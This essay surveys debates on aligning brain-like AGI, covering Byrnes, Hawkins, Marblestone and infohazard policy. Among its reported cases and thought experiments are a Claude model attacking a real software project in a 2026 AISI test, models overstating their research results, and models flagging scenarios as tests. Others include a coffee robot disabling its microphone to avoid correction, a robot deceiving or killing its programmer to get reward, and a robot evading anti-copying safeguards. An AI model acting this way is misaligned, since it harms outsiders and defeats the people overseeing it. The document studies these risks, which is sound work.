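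Evidence from 2026 is mixed. In July, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude model took harmful actions against a real outside software project. The institute replayed the scenario for "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" (October 2026). The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, uninvolved person, though when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. This resembles the gap Byrnes describes between knowing what is ethical and being moved by it, but the replays do not show which stage of training caused it.

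Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, so each generation is not necessarily worse than the last. Their outputs also more often described the scenario as a test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real situations.

In October 2026, the independent evaluator METR reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic judged that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's review gives a reason to expect the risk to rise as models become more capable, but it does not establish that reinforcement learning has already made them less trustworthy.

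### Which methods could carry over

The obvious way to try to align a brain-like AGI is feedback training, in which developers train a program to recognize good behavior and use its ratings as the reward. Byrnes objects that this works on language models because it changes them only slightly. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its pretrained state, since a model trained too hard to get high ratings may print the same word over and over. That failure is harmless because the model becomes less capable. A brain-like AGI would have to learn all of its behavior from reward, so it would need much stronger training. If it found a flaw in the program's ratings, it could exploit the flaw competently.

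A second method uses trusted AIs to supervise more powerful ones. Byrnes does not know how to make even a weak brain-like AGI trustworthy enough to start with. He also thinks supervising could corrupt the weaker AI, because it would have to learn the same new ideas that might have changed the stronger system's motives. Spot checks would not help much. If an AI had spent six months planning a company, a supervisor could hardly judge one of its decisions without repeating most of the work.

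Some researchers put their hopes in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. Byrnes supports the work but doubts it would be enough. Even if people could decipher one of the AGI's concepts, there would be millions of others, and they would keep changing as the AGI learned. A developer who stopped to check them would fall behind a less careful competitor.

Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher who works mainly on language models, disagrees with Byrnes in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 2*. He thinks that feedback training, interpretability and methods for containing untrusted AIs would carry over. If reward-driven systems become dominant, he expects developers to use language models as components and to build weaker versions first.

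This is the best reply to Byrnes, because his most pessimistic conclusion depends partly on how he defines brain-like AGI. He writes that it would involve no imitative learning, so it would not start with any human decency. A hybrid that also learned by imitation would start with some. Whether it kept any would depend on how much later training on reward changed it, and the experiments on cheating give reason for concern.

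### Whether language models can build on their own ideas

Byrnes also doubts that language models can become AGI, because he thinks they lack the human ability to generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them. When people find that a scientific theory is wrong, they remove it from the textbooks, and the next generation learns a better one. A language model can generate ideas and reject some of them, but what it works out in use normally stays in its context window, the limited text it can consult at one time, while its weights, which hold most of its knowledge, do not change.

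He proposed a test in the discussion of Byrnes's *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). Researchers would train a language model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then put textbooks on the subject in its context window. Byrnes strongly predicts that it could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. A person has to understand matrices before she can understand eigenvectors, and she builds up such ideas over weeks as her brain changes. The model would have to make sense of the whole subject again for every word it wrote, in a fixed number of processing steps.

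One commenter replied that the model could write down what it had understood and use those notes in later steps, and that with enough reinforcement learning it might learn to write explanations suited to itself. Byrnes answered that the model would be unable to follow these notes, just as it could not follow a textbook. Nobody has run the test, but the commenter agreed that current models would fail it and thought that larger ones might pass.

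Another reader pointed to Sakana AI's work on programs that turn a document directly into small changes to a model's weights. Byrnes did not think this was "real" continual learning. His standard is the ability to keep inventing knowledge and building on it, so storing new facts would not be enough.

Byrnes has changed some of his views about what language models can do. In February 2026 he withdrew his earlier claim that they would "plateau", since even chess programs keep getting better at chess. He supposed that the models' current abilities would have surprised him. He still expected them to remain weaker than people in some respects. His example of something they cannot do was to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help, and he was still using that example in June.

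The strongest challenge to his view comes from mathematics. Before the major proofs of late 2026, Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frames. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* had already described a possible counterexample, a solution that GPT-5.4 Pro produced from a single prompt, apparently with a method new to problems of that kind. In July an AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about polynomial equations (Fortune, 2026).

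In August, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) divided AI's mathematical results so far into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. That month an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), the model improved a lower bound on the fraction of zeros that obey the hypothesis. In November, a proof of the full hypothesis followed, made with AI.

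It is no longer plausible that AI can solve only problems close to those people have already solved, but part of Byrnes's claim has not been refuted. In February he allowed that a language model might reach a new mathematical concept if it was already close to existing knowledge. He doubted that the model could work with the concept for months and build others on it unless its weights changed. Proving a theorem that people have already stated does not test this. A better test would be whether AI agents could develop a theory over months without human direction, with later results depending on concepts they had introduced earlier.

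Epoch AI found evidence closer to Byrnes's view in "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better, as Byrnes would expect if models depend on ideas from their training data. But they did not fully solve the task, so a lack of new ideas was probably not the only obstacle. A single task also cannot show where the limits of language models lie.

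### If language models learn continually

Many researchers hold a view between these two and expect language models to become AGI once developers add what is missing. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that written notes and better memory will make a practical form of continual learning quite useful in 2026 and 2027. In one of its examples, Claude ignored an irrelevant note about an apple, while another model, Kimi K2.5, kept bringing it up. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems".

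Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who spent 23 years in a laboratory that modeled the brain, also expects this route. He sees a 50 to 90 percent chance that the first AI able to take control from humans will be a language model with added memory, planning and self-monitoring. He expects developers to align it with much the same methods they use now, but thinks the additions could change the result.

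Byrnes thinks that to go beyond human knowledge, such a system would need some way of deciding which of its own ideas to learn from. Without one, it would learn from its own mistakes and get worse. But if it kept whatever achieved its goals, he thinks it would gradually become ruthless. The decline seems avoidable where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics. The risk of ruthlessness is harder to dismiss, though keeping correct proofs is very different from keeping whatever brings an AI money or power. Developers could also select for good conduct, but Byrnes expects that to teach an AI to avoid getting caught misbehaving.

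Byrnes concedes that his own program will not be needed if language models reach AGI within about five years. But in *Foom & Doom 2* he also expects that such models would invent the more dangerous kind of AI themselves, unless they were wiser and better at cooperating than people are. Someone would then still have to work out a safe reward function for that AI, and it might be the language models. It would therefore matter a great deal whether they were trustworthy, even if Byrnes is right that the methods used to make them so would not work on their successors.

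## Hawkins, brain-inspired AI and the risk of publishing

Jeff Hawkins agrees with Byrnes that the way to build AGI is to find out how the brain learns, and he has a low opinion of the deep networks behind language models. His writing first got Byrnes interested in the subject. The two have nearly the same picture of the brain, but Hawkins thinks a machine built on the principles of the cortex would pose no risk of accidental catastrophe, while Byrnes thinks it could cause human extinction.

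### One algorithm in every column

Hawkins set out his theory in his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021). The human cortex is a sheet about 2.5 millimeters thick and, flattened, the size of a large dinner napkin. Hawkins divides it into many small columns and holds that they all run the same learning algorithm. Each column learns models of objects by recording what it senses and where, using a reference frame, which works like a grid of coordinates attached to the object. When someone picks up a cup, many columns model it at once and converge on a shared answer.

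Hawkins's evidence for a common cortical algorithm is that the circuits look much alike in the regions for vision, touch and language. The human cortex also expanded within a few million years, which was long enough for evolution to copy a module many times but probably too short to produce many new ones. In blind people, the visual cortex takes on other functions. People can write software, a skill no ancestor needed. Hawkins grants that regions differ somewhat in their mix of cells. When he wrote the book, he had a list of ingredients the algorithm must include, but not the complete algorithm.

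Hawkins calls everything outside the neocortex the "old brain" and thinks engineers can ignore most of its complexity. Many neuroscientists dislike the label because the earliest vertebrates already had a forerunner of the cortex half a billion years ago, and because supposedly old parts such as the thalamus take part in human thought. Byrnes accepts these corrections but thinks Hawkins is right in spirit. He also divides the brain into two subsystems, but he sorts regions by whether they learn from scratch instead of by age.

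### Why Hawkins expects no accident

Hawkins compares the cortex to a map, which can guide a traveler but "has no motivations on its own". Greed and the urge to survive come from the old brain, which he does not plan to copy. He expects designers to choose a machine's goals and add safety features, much as a modern car brakes for an obstacle even when the driver does not.

Hawkins argues that a machine could pursue a harmful goal to the end only if two unlikely things happened. It would have to accept one request and then ignore all later ones, which nobody would design it to do. It would also have to control enough of the world's resources to stop people from shutting it down. Society already guards against that kind of power, for example by requiring several people to launch a nuclear missile.

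Byrnes admires Hawkins for taking responsibility for where his research might lead. In *Two subsystems* he replies to Hawkins that "a cortex by itself was never the plan". Hawkins himself imagines robots building a settlement on Mars and does not want them lying around in the sun, so they would need something to judge their plans. Hawkins says that in an animal, the cortex might propose crossing a field where tigers live, and the old brain reacts to the thought of tigers and rejects the plan. Byrnes wants to know what code would do this in a robot.

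The code would have to be fairly simple, because a judge that understood the world would need motives of its own. But if the robot needs an oxygen machine, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant, then the judge has to favor plans for finding lubricant without knowing what lubricant is. Byrnes proposes that the judge learn, step by step, which patterns of activity in the artificial cortex tend to lead to the settlement. These learned judgments are a value function, and can go wrong in all the ways he thinks a value function can.

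He also uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell to show how a machine could ignore its owner even though nobody designed it to. A robot wants only to fetch coffee, and it sees its owner coming to ask for tea instead. It predicts that if it hears the request, it will start wanting tea and the coffee will never arrive. Its judge still rates plans by whether they lead to coffee, so switching off the microphone rates higher than listening.

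Safety features have a similar problem. Programmers could add a module that stops the robot from copying its own code, but a robot that wanted to copy itself would look for a way around the module. Byrnes would still add it because it would help while the robot was learning, but he expects it to keep working only if the robot comes to want it there.

The coffee example refutes Hawkins's claim that a machine would ignore later requests only if someone designed it to. It does not show that real machines would have such single-minded goals or could take control of the resources they needed, so Hawkins's second condition still needs a separate answer.

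### Replies from Hawkins's readers

Byrnes posted *My "Thousand Brains" book review* on the forum of Numenta, Hawkins's company. Other members replied, though Hawkins did not. One argued that if an AI running a company went rogue, the FBI and the Department of Defense would have their own AIs to stop it. Byrnes asked what code would make the FBI's AI follow its orders in both letter and spirit. The member suggested rewarding it for each rogue AI it caught, but conceded that this had the same kind of flaw as rewarding a company's AI for a high share price.

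He then proposed using many measures at once, as animals do. For example, a company's AI might earn reward when the share price rises and lose some for each lawsuit. Several measures would be harder to game than one. But share price and lawsuits both depend on outward results, so an AI that could hide its wrongdoing would do well on both.

Another member suggested that the owner could reward and punish the machine directly. Byrnes imagined a programmer who presses a button whenever a robot behaves well. A robot that came to like the programmer's approval might deceive the programmer when it could get away with it. One that came to like the programmer pressing the button might force the programmer to keep pressing, and one that just liked the button being pressed might kill the programmer and press it itself. All three could behave identically during training, so the programmer could not tell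 from their behavior which one had developed.

A third member came closer to what Hawkins has in mind, a cortex that only makes predictions. It could say whether it will rain next month, for example, without wanting anything. Byrnes was once "enamored" with this kind of tool for a month or two. He lost enthusiasm partly because he came to think that reward guides people's choice of what to think about next, so a system without it would be poor at hard problems. He also doubted that people would be satisfied with a machine that only answered questions. Language models have since achieved more through prediction alone than his first reason suggests. His second reason still seems right, since developers went on to train those models with reward and use them as agents.

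### Where noble motives come from

Byrnes suspects that Hawkins attributes the motives people are proud of, such as the wish to understand the universe, to the cortex and the embarrassing ones to the old brain. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes argues that all motives ultimately come from the Steering Subsystem, and that the better parts of Hawkins's book imply this. In chapter 10, Hawkins says the cortex builds a picture of the world that "by itself has no goals or values". In chapter 16, he says that "we" are the model of ourselves in the neocortex, and that we can imagine a better future but an "ignorant brute, the old brain" could ruin it. Byrnes objects that if we are the model and the model has no values, we could not hope for anything.

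Hawkins could use the words "by itself" to reconcile the two chapters. He could say that a cortex picks up values over a lifetime of being connected to an old brain, and that these are the values "we" hold. But that would weaken his case that such machines are safe, because it would mean that a learning system with no goals of its own acquired some from its built-in drives and then turned against those drives. Hawkins approves of this and includes a section on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain. If an AI did the same to the reward function its makers wrote, that would be a case of inner misalignment, and Byrnes uses Hawkins himself as an example of it in his review.

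The inconsistency between the two chapters is not evidence about where motives come from in the brain. Byrnes's first objection does not depend on their origin, because even if some noble motives did arise in the cortex, Hawkins would still have to say what the rest of the machine rewards.

### Which part of the brain to understand first

If the danger depends on the part of the machine Hawkins leaves aside, it matters which part researchers understand first. Differential technological development means choosing which research to speed up or delay so that safety knowledge arrives before dangerous capability. In 2023 Byrnes applied this idea to connectomics, the mapping of how neurons connect. He wants researchers to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem first, especially the circuits behind social instincts, and the cortex's learning algorithm much later.

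If the order were reversed, people would have algorithms capable of AGI before anyone knew how to make an AGI compassionate. They could build one without that knowledge, because Byrnes thinks a machine can become intelligent without social instincts. He thinks a competent researcher might need only a couple of tries to set up the drives it does need, such as curiosity, though he adds that this could also be very hard.

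Byrnes thinks neuroscience is working in the wrong order. Nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They ask how reward changes what the brain has learned, while Byrnes wants to know how the brain computes the reward. He also thinks the cortex is easier to understand than the circuits that compute reward, so researchers are likely to understand it first unless they deliberately prioritize reward.

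Byrnes wants the cortex to be understood late mainly because alignment researchers would have more time. He also considered that another kind of AI might arrive first, that competition between countries could get better or worse, and that chips will probably get cheaper. He didn't find any of these a strong reason for or against delay.

Byrnes supports connectomics because he expects it to help much more with the steering circuits than with the cortex. The connections in an adult cortex mostly reflect what one animal has learned, so a map of them would be like a printout of a trained network's weights and would reveal the learning rule only indirectly. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, the genome lays down hundreds of special-purpose circuits, and a map would show much of their design. Researchers have mapped few of these circuits in detail, except those relevant to a disease. They know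 a lot about the hunger circuits, for example, because of obesity.

Laughter is one example of how a map might help test Byrnes's ideas. In the Future of Life Institute's April 2025 podcast *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, he predicts that a cluster of cells, probably in the hypothalamus, triggers laughter when it receives signals of both bodily arousal and calm. Researchers have found the brainstem cells that produce the movements of laughing, so they could trace the connections back from there and check whether any group of cells has the two inputs he predicts. He says his ideas about compassion are further from being testable in this way.

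Another of Byrnes's predictions weakens his case for connectomics. He expects that once someone understands in outline how the brain figures things out, engineers will be able to fill in the details from some 100,000 existing papers. Maps of the cortex would add to that literature, so even if they contributed little to discovering the algorithm, they might shorten the time between its discovery and a working machine. Byrnes could reply that the literature is already so large that more maps would make little difference. Mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem first would be more cautious, but his general support for connectomics does not require that order.

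Understanding the steering circuits might not be enough either. Byrnes told the Future of Life Institute that a single innate drive might produce both a sense of justice and jealousy, in which case programmers could not simply copy the sense of justice and leave out the jealousy. He also wondered whether his sketch of the social instincts was already detailed enough that more neuroscience would bring diminishing returns. He had gone back to working directly on reward functions and planned to return to neuroscience if he got stuck.

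### Marblestone's case for the steering system

Adam Marblestone argues for this research in Asterisk, focusing more on what it could reveal than on delaying anything. He divides AI research into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and thinks researchers have largely mastered the first two. They have explored training signals much less, and he believes there is still a lot to learn about these from the brain.

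His best example is birdsong. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and then practices it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to whether each note came closer to the memorized version. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress this error signal. The reward therefore depends on a memory and the social setting as well as the sound. This supports Byrnes's view that a brain can base rewards on something it has learned, though copying a song is much simpler than caring about another creature.

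Marblestone also cites a study from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company, though not necessarily to be kind to other mice. Byrnes told the Future of Life Institute that this work was inspirational but did not help him very directly.

Marblestone proposes comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts. He expects this kind of research to require very large brain-mapping projects and take more than a few years. He also warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligence, and says that Byrnes's model has little relevance to AI safety if language models reach AGI.

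Marblestone's essay also raises a difficulty for Byrnes that he does not discuss. If AI researchers have already mastered learning rules, withholding research on the cortex will not delay AGI by much. Byrnes's policy makes sense only if the cortex uses a substantially better algorithm than the ones AI developers already have. If Marblestone is right, there is still good reason to study the steering system, but less reason to worry about who studies the cortex.

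### What Byrnes keeps to himself

Byrnes publishes his work on the steering system, including rough code for social instincts, and encourages others to improve it. He is more guarded about how to build a capable machine. When the podcast's host asked what stops language models from becoming AGI, he called it "a little bit of an annoying question". He said there is no reason to share his ideas if they are wrong, and that if they are right they are "infohazards", information that could do harm if it spread, because they might speed up AGI. He discusses the limits of language models privately with safety researchers but leaves out the more sensitive details.

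*Endgame Safety for AGI* responds to safety researchers who say they need this kind of information. Byrnes says that if he knew something essential for building AGI that would also lead someone else to a useful safety idea, he would keep it to himself, because another researcher will publish it sooner or later. The safety idea can wait until then, and there is plenty of other safety work to do in the meantime. If a company such as DeepMind discovers such information and keeps it secret, its safety team can use it, and the company will have more time because its rivals don't know it.

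Byrnes took a firm position on one extreme case in a debate with MadHatter (2023), a pseudonymous writer who argued in *My Mental Model of Infohazards* that nothing can be very dangerous once everyone knows how it works. Byrnes listed several discoveries that he thought people should not publish, including an easy way to run a misaligned AGI on a consumer graphics chip. MadHatter proposed telling the authorities first and publishing later, starting from the 90 days customary for software flaws. Byrnes replied that a deadline makes no sense when nobody can build a defense in time, and gave the example of a recipe for a new pandemic virus. A software company can usually repair a flaw within 90 days, but nobody knows how long it would take to learn to align an AGI.

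Byrnes told the Future of Life Institute that brain-like AGI may need only "a consumer GPU or two", and that he expects it to come from people posting papers and code online. If he is right, governments could not control it by watching large data centers, and the timing of publication would matter a great deal.

Byrnes does not offer a general rule for deciding what to publish. He withholds his own views on how to build AGI and opposes publication in extreme cases like these, but most neuroscience is less clear-cut. A paper on one part of the cortex may bring AGI slightly closer while also helping doctors or safety researchers. Byrnes wants the cortex to be understood late, but that preference is not enough to decide whether such a paper should be published.

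Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and AI, thinks safety researchers keep too many secrets. Readers discussing his essay in *The Problem with Infohazards as a Concept* quoted his complaint that ideas people had described to him as extremely dangerous had often been in the published literature for years. He thinks researchers should call an idea dangerous only if it clearly improves real AI systems at scale, is not already widely known, and has no use for safety. One commenter objected that this test would miss the first steps toward a new kind of AI. Early rocket parts would not have improved any airplane, and one piece of a theory of the brain may not produce impressive results until someone finds the others.

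Byrnes's critics can also point to his own series, which describes a capable design in some detail. But Hawkins and Dileep George had already published similar divisions of the brain, and Marblestone notes that the overall picture overlaps with the AI researcher Yann LeCun's proposed route to AGI. The series leaves out how the cortex learns, which is the part Byrnes most wants to delay. It has probably given little help to anyone building AGI, although a clear account of the design could attract talented people to work on that part.

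Others may also find the algorithm without his help. Byrnes suspects there may be one best way to do what the brain does. He compares it to the fast Fourier transform, an efficient method for a common calculation that people invented more than once. Readers of Millidge's essay argued about how much individual inventors speed up discoveries. Several groups were close to inventing the transistor, so its inventors probably brought it forward only a little. One reader thought nobody else was close to Claude Shannon's main results in information theory. The cortex's algorithm looks more like the transistor, because so many laboratories are studying the cortex. If so, one researcher's silence would delay the discovery only slightly, though it would also do little harm.

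The more serious drawback of withholding ideas is that it limits criticism. A commenter on *Endgame Safety for AGI* argued that engineers cannot solve a problem they are not allowed to discuss freely. Byrnes can reply that most safety work does not depend on what he withholds, and his public work on social instincts supports this. But he asks people to prepare for brain-like AGI partly because he thinks language models will fall short and the brain's method will need very little computing power. He has published some of his reasons for these views and withheld others. Critics cannot check the reasons he withholds, so other people should not give them much weight.
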